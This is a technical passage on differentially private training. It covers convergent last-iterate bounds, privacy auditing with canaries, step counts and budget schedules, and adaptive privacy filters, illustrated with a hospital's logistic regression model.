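A λ-strongly convex loss has curvature of at least λ in every direction, so with a suitable step size η, each update multiplies the distance between two runs by about 1 − ηλ. Earlier differences between the runs therefore shrink exponentially, even when the parameter set is unbounded.

Chourasia and colleagues proved the first convergent bound of this kind for full-batch training. They require λ-strongly convex, β-smooth losses with bounded gradient sensitivity, a step size below 1/β, and a random start from a Gaussian with variance ησ²/λ per coordinate, projected onto the permitted set. In the notation used here, the final model satisfies

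ρ = (2Δ²/(λησ²)) · (1 − e^(−ληT/2)).

The proof models each step as a short continuous diffusion and tracks how fast the Rényi divergence between the two runs changes. The gradient difference raises the divergence at a constant rate. The noise lowers it at a rate that increases with the divergence, which follows from a log-Sobolev inequality, a property of distributions that guarantees fast mixing. The divergence levels off when the two effects balance.

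Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer. Suppose that the gradient is λθ plus a fixed vector for each record. A difference from k steps ago then shrinks by cᵏ, where c = 1 − ηλ, and so does the noise from that step. The final model is Gaussian. One record can shift it by ηΔ(1 + c + … + c^(T−1)), and its variance per coordinate is η²σ²(1 + c² + … + c^(2(T−1))). Dividing the squared shift by twice the variance gives

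ρ = (Δ²/(2σ²)) · (1 + c)(1 − c^T) / ((1 − c)(1 + c^T)).

Bok and colleagues proved that no λ-strongly convex, β-smooth loss with the same gradient sensitivity gives weaker privacy, as long as η ≤ 2/(λ + β). The guarantee is also exactly μ-Gaussian differential privacy, with μ = √(2ρ).

Their proof uses an imaginary third run instead of a shifted divergence. The third run starts where one real run is at some intermediate step, follows a changing mixture of the two real runs' updates, and ends exactly where the other real run ends. With this construction, the proof can track the whole trade-off between false alarms and misses, which Rényi bounds only approximate.

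The hospital can make its logistic loss strongly convex by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which leaves Δ unchanged. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the ordinary sum gives ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1.99 for every λ. If only the final model is released, the results are:

| Penalty λ | ρ, Chourasia and colleagues | Exact ρ, Bok and colleagues | Exact ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.0999 | 1.99 |
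| 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.092 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | 0.24 |

The privacy loss levels off after roughly 2/(ηλ) steps, so only larger penalties help. But larger penalties restrict the model. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient λθ cancels the average gradient, which has length at most 1, so θ has length at most 1/λ. With λ = 1, θ has length at most 1, which may be too short to fit the data well.

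Bok and colleagues also tested their bounds on regularised logistic regression for classifying handwritten digits, with batches in a fixed order and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 200 passes through the data, composition gave ε = 83.8, the best earlier Rényi bound gave 9.9 and theirs gave 7.6. Test accuracy rose from 90.1 per cent after 50 passes to 91.4 per cent after 200, but an ε of 7.6 is still a weak guarantee.

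### Noise added once, before training

If nobody sees the intermediate models, training may not need fresh noise at every step. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, draw a single Gaussian vector z before training, add the linear term ⟨z, θ⟩ to the loss, and run ordinary gradient descent for N steps. The intermediate models must stay secret because every step uses the exact gradient plus the same z. An attacker with three successive models could subtract one step from the next, cancel z, and obtain the exact difference between two gradients.

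Older proofs for this kind of noise apply only to the exact minimum of the perturbed loss, where the unperturbed loss's gradient equals −z and so identifies the z that produced the model. Real training stops before reaching that minimum. Watkins and Arora prove that after enough steps, each final model within the relevant range comes from exactly one z, and that this mapping is smooth enough to compare the output densities on neighbouring datasets. Their theorem covers models whose prediction depends on a weighted sum of bounded features, trained with a λ-strongly convex penalty, a smooth convex loss such as logistic loss, and a step size of at most 1/β. The starting point must not depend on z. They construct a case where starting at a point proportional to z completely cancels the noise in the released model.

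In their example, with a million records, 10,000 parameters and λ = 0.01, a run of 1,500 steps is (1, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private. For the hospital, with λ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step size, the theorem shows that 104 steps are enough for the same guarantee if z has standard deviation 0.001 per coordinate. The main benefit is less computation rather than better accuracy. If the loss has curvature 0.1 in every direction, both this method and the noisy run with λ = 0.1 end with noise of about 0.01 per coordinate in the final model.

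### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, the final model can reveal information about an early step, however many steps follow. For example, a model with one parameter might have a loss with a sharp ridge where the first step is likely to land. With batches of 100 and noise multiplier 1, a patient in the first batch shifts the landing point by one standard deviation of the noise, which changes the odds of landing to the left or right of the ridge. On either side, the other patients' gradients then push the parameter away from the ridge up to about a hundred times as hard as the noise, so it never crosses back. An attacker who sees only which side the final model is on can guess whether the patient took part with 69 per cent accuracy, the same as an attacker who saw the first noisy gradient.

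*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes the same obstacle in general terms. Two runs on either side of a boundary between valleys move apart, so the updates aren't contractive there and the proof fails. The paper also mentions simple non-convex examples in which the privacy loss grows without limit.

Some bounds survive if the loss is only slightly non-convex. Kong and Ribero (2024), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-sampled DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, assume that adding (m/2)‖θ‖² would make each loss convex, for some m. An update can then stretch distances, but only by a factor c of about √(1 + ηm). After s steps, the share of a single step's ρ that remains is

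c^(2(s−1)) / (1 + c² + … + c^(2(s−1))).

With c = 1 this is 1/s, as in the convex case. With c = 1.01 it is about 1/37 after 64 steps and never falls below about 1/51, and with c = 1.1 it never falls below 17 per cent. The analysis allows clipping and needs no Lipschitz constant, but the bound grows with the number of passes through the data. The analysis also assumes that the changed record is in the first batch of each pass, which leaves the most time for later noise to hide it.

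For a bounded set they have a bound that doesn't grow with T. With the hospital's numbers, it gives ρ of about 500,000, which is too large to be useful, because it compares the diameter of the whole set with the noise of a single step. On a bounded set, the noise in the last step always gives some finite guarantee, so one has to compute the value of a convergent bound to know whether it is useful. Watkins and Arora report that in 2025 Chien and Li obtained a convergent bound on a bounded set under a much weaker smoothness condition, without assuming convexity. That bound would be useful to the hospital if it levels off below 0.1.

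*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the idea to training without gradients. Such methods evaluate the loss at two nearby settings of the parameters and move along a random direction according to the difference, which saves a lot of memory when fine-tuning large language models. The noise usually lies only along that direction, so it can't hide earlier differences in other directions. Chien, Chen and Li add a small amount of noise in every direction and obtain a bound that levels off for smooth convex losses. Their analysis also shows a benefit from using several perpendicular directions per step, which ordinary composition doesn't show. For non-convex losses, the bound has to be computed numerically.

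### Measuring the leak by attacking trained models

An audit approaches the question from the other side. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit attacks the training algorithm and derives a lower limit from how well the attack works. The auditor chooses an unusual record, called a canary, such as an image with the wrong label. They train many models with it and many without it, and then try to tell the two groups apart, often by checking whether the model's loss on the canary is suspiciously low. If the attack detects the canary with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability f, then

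ε ≥ log((p − δ)/f).

Both rates are estimates, so the auditor has to replace them with cautious confidence limits, and tight limits require training many models. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind and the attack never makes a mistake. At 95 per cent confidence for each rate, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.3 per cent, so the audit can't prove an ε above 5.8, however much the models leak.

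Small values of ε are hard to measure too. In the worst case for the hospital, a linear loss, the best attack is right 58.8 per cent of the time, which proves only that ε ≥ 0.36. An attack with one false alarm in 100,000 would prove a bound of about 1.9, close to the true 1.99, but measuring a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of training runs. Many auditors therefore assume that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, in which case 58.8 per cent implies μ = 0.447 and so ε = 1.99. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* warns that this assumption can overstate the leak, as can choosing the best of many attacks on the same set of models.

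The result also depends on whether the auditor sees every intermediate model or only the last, and on how the auditor controls the canary. In an input-space attack, the auditor inserts a real record, such as an altered image, as the canary. In a gradient-space attack, the auditor chooses the canary's gradient directly, which the standard proof allows but an outsider usually can't do.

Audits in 2021 and 2023 with gradient-space canaries came close to the proved ε. Later audits came close even when the attacker saw only the final model, and one used a planted image. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes such results as typically within 30 per cent of the proved value. For ordinary DP-SGD on neural networks, then, hiding the intermediate models doesn't reliably give much extra protection against an attack that uses a well-designed canary. But audits test particular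 datasets and attacks, so these results don't show how much a typical patient's record leaks.

The same paper, from August 2026, tries to lower the audited ε without weakening the proof. Periodically during training, it scores each record, for example by the length of its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring records. A record's score may depend on the record itself and the privately trained model, but not directly on any other record. Dropping the k highest-scoring records from each of two neighbouring datasets therefore leaves them neighbours, so the proved ε is unchanged. In the paper's tests with planted records and access only to the final model, the audited ε fell, in some cases to nearly zero, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

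The paper leaves open whether an audited ε near zero means that the filtered algorithm leaks less than the proof allows or that current attacks rely on the kind of unusual record the filter removes. It also tests canaries built to evade the filter and gradient-space attacks, which it treats as a possible weakness. Like clipping, the filter would probably affect the hospital's patients with rare conditions most, but by dropping their records entirely. The paper reports only a mild effect on minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

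## Choosing the number of steps and dividing the budget

With its total fixed at ρ = 0.1, the hospital still has to decide how many steps to take and how much of ρ to give each one. For convex losses, a short calculation shows that training gains little after the first several hundred steps. Giving some steps more of the budget than others can help, although the measured gains are mostly small.

### Accuracy after T steps

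Let F(θ) be the average loss over all records, θ* its minimiser in the permitted set, and D an upper bound on the distance from θ₀ to θ*. Projection never moves a point away from θ*, so each step satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨yₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²‖yₜ‖².

Now average over the noise in the step. Because the noise has mean zero, the middle term keeps only the exact gradient gₜ, and convexity makes ⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ at least F(θₜ) − F(θ*). The last term averages to at most η²(L² + dσ²). Adding these inequalities over T steps bounds the average excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum, by

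D²/(2ηT) + η(L² + dσ²)/2.

The step size η = D/√(T(L² + dσ²)) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes D·√((L² + dσ²)/T). This bound applies to the average of the T models, which the hospital can publish without using more of the privacy budget.

Under a fixed budget, the noise variance has to be σ² = 2TL²/(n²ρ). Substituting it gives

excess loss ≤ D·L·√(1/T + 2d/(n²ρ)).

The term 1/T is the error of ordinary gradient descent after T steps. The other term is the error added by the privacy noise. It doesn't depend on T because, for a fixed privacy budget, doubling the number of steps doubles the noise variance in each step, but averaging the noise over twice as many steps offsets this increase.

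The two terms are equal at T = n²ρ/(2d), which is 500 steps for the hospital. At that point a typical noise vector is as long as the longest possible gradient.

| Steps T | Typical length of the noise in one step | Bound on excess loss, in units of DL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.110 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 3.16 | 0.047 |
| 20,000 | 6.32 | 0.045 |

Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, the starting model's excess loss is at most DL. The hospital's 1,000 steps guarantee an excess loss of at most 5.5 per cent of DL, and no number of steps brings the guarantee below about 4.5 per cent. Halving this limit requires twice as many patients, four times the ρ or a quarter of the parameters.

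Extra steps are harmless only if the step size shrinks to match. If the hospital kept the step size that suits 1,000 steps and ran for 10,000, the bound would rise to 0.19, which is worse than the bound for 100 steps.

The formula for T depends only on n, d and ρ, so choosing T this way uses none of the privacy budget. Finding the best T by trial runs on the patients' data would use some of it.

### How close this is to the best possible

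Bassily and colleagues proved that no (ε, δ)-private algorithm can guarantee an average excess loss below a constant times DL · min(1, √d/(nε)), where D is now the diameter of the permitted set. In the cases they used to prove this, each record is a vector x, the loss is linear in θ, and the permitted set is a ball or a cube. The best θ then points along the average of the records, so a private algorithm that found a good θ would also reveal d separate averages fairly accurately. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible under differential privacy unless n is at least of order √d/ε.

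To compare the two bounds, we can use the standard conversion, under which √ρ is roughly ε/(2√log(1/δ)) when ρ is small. The floor from noisy gradient descent becomes

2√2 · DL · √(d · log(1/δ))/(nε).

This bound depends on d, n and ε in the same way as the lower bound and is larger only by a constant and a factor of √log(1/δ), which is 3.7 for the hospital. The 2014 upper bound of Bassily and colleagues had a factor of log²(n/δ), about 530 here. Both comparisons leave out constants, but they show how much of the older bound came from the accounting.

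The lower bound covers every private algorithm, so on these hard cases a faster optimiser can save computation but can't reduce the error by more than logarithmic and constant factors. On other problems, fewer steps can mean a smaller error. Marchis and Loh study generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a fixed number of parameters. When the permitted ball is too small to contain the true parameter, their accelerated method needs about log n steps and has an error of about 1/(nε). The earlier analysis they compare with used (nε)^(2/3) steps and had an error of 1/(nε)^(2/3). For n = 10,000 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 0.002 to 0.0001.

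If the loss is λ-strongly convex, the best achievable error is much smaller. When L and the diameter both equal 1, the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues is d/(n²ε²), the square of the general rate.

The argument for T steps doesn't extend to neural networks. Without convexity, a step against the gradient may not move towards θ*, so the key inequality fails. If clipping shortens any gradients, the noisy gradient is also biased, and more steps don't remove the bias. High dimension is another problem. With ten million parameters and the hospital's n and ρ, the floor would be 1.4DL, which is worse than the bound for an untrained model. Training could still work, but the bound can't predict the result.

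The bound also concerns the loss on the hospital's own patients. The loss on new patients has a further sampling error of order 1/√n, or 0.01 here, which is smaller than the privacy floor.

### Dividing ρ between the steps

The total ρ is the sum of the per-step values, so any division ρ₁ + … + ρ_T = ρ gives the same guarantee if the hospital fixes it before the run. The noise affects the convex bound above only through its average variance, which for a fixed ρ is smallest when all steps have equal noise. The earlier split, with a variance of 0.0003 for the first 500 steps and 0.00015 for the rest, therefore raises the average variance to 0.000225 and the bound from 0.055 to 0.057.

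An uneven division helps when noise from some steps does more damage to the final model. Suppose that step t adds aₜ/ρₜ to the final error, where aₜ measures how much of its noise survives to the end. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σₜ aₜ/ρₜ ≥ (Σₜ √aₜ)²/ρ,

with equality when ρₜ is proportional to √aₜ. Hong and colleagues and *When to spend privacy* both derive this square-root rule.

Strong convexity makes late noise matter more. Suppose that the loss has curvature 0.1 in every direction and the step size is 0.1. Each step then shrinks earlier errors by a factor of 0.99, and the best ρₜ grows by about 1 per cent per step. For the hospital's 1,000 steps, the results are:

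| Division of ρ = 0.1 | Typical length of the noise in the final model | Share of the starting error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.004% |
| Equal, 300 steps | 0.55 | 4.9% |
| Square-root rule, 1,000 steps | 0.45 | 0.004% |

The square-root rule cuts the noise variance by a factor of five. A shorter run with equal noise gets much of the same benefit, because it uses no privacy budget on early steps whose effect later steps would erase.

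For this loss, the square-root rule gives the same final noise as finding the exact minimiser and adding Gaussian noise to it once. The final model alone then has ρ = 0.1, the full sum over the steps, compared with ρ ≈ 0.020 under equal noise, so hiding the intermediate models no longer reduces ρ. A hospital can therefore lower the noise or claim a smaller ρ for the final model, but not both.

Hong and colleagues prove a more general version for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient length to be at least a constant multiple of the excess loss. All strongly convex losses meet it, and so do some non-convex ones. With equal noise, their bound on the excess loss is of order d·log n/(n²ρ), and the best schedule reduces it to d/(n²ρ). The logarithm appears because gradient descent needs about log n steps to make the effect of its starting point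 negligible, and an equal division gives each step the same share of the budget. The best schedule depends on the curvature of the loss, which a developer often doesn't know. Momentum reduces the need for a schedule because it averages gradients across steps and so evens out their influence. In theory, noise that increases over time even works better in a short run with momentum.

### What uneven budgets gain in practice

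Yu and colleagues tested decreasing noise on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with a total of ρ = 0.78. They shuffled the data and charged each epoch once, by the rule for disjoint batches. Their comparison includes runs with equal noise and the same number of epochs as each schedule:

| Noise schedule | Epochs | Test accuracy | Equal noise, same number of epochs |
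|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 100 | 91.9% | |
| Decreasing with time | 38 | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Decreasing in stages | 31 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Exponential decrease | 71 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Polynomial decrease | 44 | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Decreasing when validation accuracy stalls | 64 | 93.0% | 92.6% |

The decreasing-noise schedules beat the 100-epoch run by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Stopping earlier accounts for 0.6 to 1.0 of that, and decreasing the noise adds 0.3 to 0.6. Trained without noise, the same network reaches 97.0 per cent after 100 epochs.

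Gains were larger on two other tasks. On a breast cancer dataset, exponential decrease raised accuracy by about 3 points, but the test set had only 123 patients, so 3 points is about four patients. On CIFAR-10, with a network pre-trained on public images, exponential decrease gained 2 points and the validation-based schedule gained 4. Yu and colleagues chose decay rates for these tasks by training a model with each candidate rate. A real deployment would have to count that search against its privacy budget or run it on public data.

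Hong and colleagues tried to avoid using privacy budget to tune their schedule by tuning it on random synthetic data. They trained a small network on up to 1,000 digit images at ρ = 0.196, and the exponential schedule gave lower loss and higher accuracy than equal noise as the number of images grew. However, they did not count their search for the best number of steps against the privacy budget.

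In *When to spend privacy* (October 2026), the most recent of these studies, Biccari and Song optimise the whole schedule on public data before private training starts, minimising the expected squared distance between the noisy final model and the one the same run would reach without noise. On an image classifier with a constant learning rate (the step size), the optimised schedule was almost flat and reduced this distance by less than 0.02 per cent. When the learning rate jumped partway through, the reduction was 27 per cent, and test accuracy at ρ = 0.25 rose from 68.6 to 69.4 per cent.

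The noise from a step enters the model multiplied by the step size, so the square-root rule makes ρₜ proportional to ηₜ if nothing else differs between steps. In that test, this much simpler rule also reduced the distance by 27 per cent.

Biccari and Song found no general reason to save budget for late steps. When they trained only the last part of a network, the best schedules used more of the budget at the start, and full optimisation reduced the squared distance by 8 per cent compared with equal noise at ρ = 0.5. The average advantage of full optimisation over a schedule based on a linear approximation of training was not statistically significant.

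### Choosing the budget during the run

Lee and Kifer's *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget* adjusts each step's privacy budget to how training is going, which a schedule fixed in advance can't do. They observe that gradients are large early on, so a rough measurement is enough, and small near the optimum, where more precision is necessary. The length of a noisy gradient is a poor guide to whether it is still useful. In one of their runs on census data, the noise had length 0.5 and the true gradient shrank from 0.73 to 0.05 in ten steps, but the loss kept falling, from 0.69 to 0.38.

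Lee and Kifer therefore test each noisy gradient directly:

1. Measure the gradient with Gaussian noise, at some cost in ρ.
2. Compute the loss at 20 candidate step sizes along that direction, including zero, and pick the smallest with a private selection method that has its own cost.
3. If the winner is a positive step size, take the step.
4. If the winner is zero, the gradient was probably too noisy. Increase the gradient budget from ρ_old to ρ_new, measure again with only the difference ρ_new − ρ_old, and return to the selection.

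Measuring the gradient a second time wastes no privacy budget, because the average of the two noisy gradients, weighted by their budgets, has the same variance as a single measurement that uses all of ρ_new. Training ends when the budget runs out, and the program discards any update that would exceed it.

Lee and Kifer compared their method with five other private algorithms on logistic regression. At ε = 0.05, it was the most accurate on all but one dataset. Above ε = 0.8, SGD with random batches and the moments accountant did better because its accounting includes the privacy gained from sampling. Lee and Kifer report that a single SGD step already used ε ≈ 0.576 under that accountant at δ = 10⁻⁸. This is log(10⁸)/32, the smallest ε possible for an accountant limited to moments up to order 32, however much noise is added. Some of their method's advantage at small ε therefore probably came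 from this limit rather than from the training method.

Computing a step size only from earlier noisy gradients uses no extra privacy budget, but Lee and Kifer's line search uses the private losses, and its results determine how much budget later steps use. This makes the noise levels, and therefore the values of ρₜ, random. The ordinary composition theorem needs a fixed ρₜ for each step that holds for every earlier output. Suppose the hospital uses ρ = 0.02 on some first steps and then, depending on the result, uses ρ = 0.08 on either more gradients or a comparison of checkpoints. Every possible run uses a total of 0.1, but adding the largest possible ρ for the first steps, the extra gradients and the comparison gives 0.18.

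*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) was the first study of this problem, and notes that it isn't even clear how to define differential privacy when the parameters can change in response to results. It introduced privacy filters, which are rules for stopping an analysis before it exceeds a preset budget, and privacy odometers, which have no preset budget and give a running bound on the privacy loss.

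For zCDP, the filter is as simple as one could hope. Before each step, add its ρₜ to the running sum, and run the step only if the sum stays within ρ. The whole run then satisfies ρ-zCDP, with no penalty for adapting. To see why, let Zₜ be the privacy loss of step t and consider, for any order α above 1,

exp( (α − 1)·Σₜ Zₜ − α(α − 1)·Σₜ ρₜ ).

This has an average of at most 1, by the same step-by-step averaging as in the proof that treated the whole run as a single release. The analyst can choose the next ρₜ during the run because fixing the earlier outputs also fixes ρₜ. The filter keeps Σₜ ρₜ at or below ρ on every path, and the zCDP condition follows.

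Lee and Kifer (2018) relied on this conclusion without proving it separately, as did Yu and colleagues (2019) for their validation-based schedule. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later proved filter theorems that cover it. The 2022 paper and *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) also allow each step a small probability of failure.

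Filters also work for steps with a pure ε guarantee. The filter in the 2020 paper converts each εₜ to ½εₜ² and stops before the sum exceeds the largest ρ that implies the target (ε, δ). For a target of (2, 10⁻⁶), the standard conversion gives ρ = 0.0676, which allows 54 steps at ε = 0.05, however the analyst chooses them.

Some other kinds of accounting work less well when the budget adapts. A Rényi filter tracks the divergence at one order, and *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) explains that the analyst must in general fix that order before the run. zCDP avoids this problem because its bound covers all orders at once. For accountants that track the full trade-off between false alarms and misses, *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the natural rule of stopping when the accumulated curve reaches the target is invalid in general, even for Gaussian steps on random batches.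 Gaussian differential privacy is an exception, so the hospital can adapt the noise in its full-batch steps and still report ε = 1.99 at the end. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) studies which other definitions allow a filter with as tight a guarantee as a budget fixed in advance. Pure differential privacy is one of them, and its filter adds up the ε values.

A filter also lets the hospital use any leftover budget. If training stops at step 600 because accuracy on public data has levelled off, the remaining 0.04 can be used for a private comparison of checkpoints or a later analysis. The reported ρ is still 0.1. Reporting the smaller amount actually used requires an odometer, whose bounds can be somewhat worse.

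### Charging each person separately

Every ρ so far is calculated for a patient whose gradient has the largest permitted length at every step. Most patients' gradients are shorter, especially once the model predicts their outcomes well. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* takes advantage of these shorter gradients by running a separate filter for each person.

The method suits add/remove neighbours, where a patient's effect on a step depends only on their own gradient. With the divisor fixed at n, patient i's cost at step t is

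ρᵢ,ₜ = ‖gᵢ,ₜ‖²/(2n²σ²),

where gᵢ,ₜ is the patient's gradient at that step. The hospital keeps a running sum for each patient and leaves a patient out of all further steps when the next one would exceed the limit. A limit of 0.025 per patient corresponds to the hospital's ρ of 0.1 under replace neighbours. A patient whose gradient always has length 1 reaches this limit after 1,000 steps, while one whose gradient always has length 0.5 can stay for 4,000.

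The guarantee holds for every patient because the decision to drop a patient depends only on that patient's record and the noisy outputs so far. Given those outputs, adding one patient never changes whether another stays, so the average gradients with and without that patient still differ by a single term.

The hospital can also use the savings to add less noise. If no patient's gradients had a root-mean-square length above 0.5 over the run, it could halve σ without dropping anyone, which would also halve the privacy floor in the convex bound. If some patients have much longer gradients, the hospital drops them early and the model learns less from them. As with clipping, these are likely to be the patients the model already fits worst.

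The individual totals are sensitive. A small total shows that the model found a patient's outcome easy to predict, and a list of patients who reached the limit would reveal which ones are unusual. The hospital can safely tell each patient their own total, since it depends only on the noisy outputs and that patient's record. Publicly, it can state only the common limit of 0.025 or release a noisy summary. Since each total is at most 0.025, one patient can change the average over 10,000 patients by at most 0.0000025. Publishing that average with noise of standard deviation 0.0001 would add about 0.0003 to ρ.
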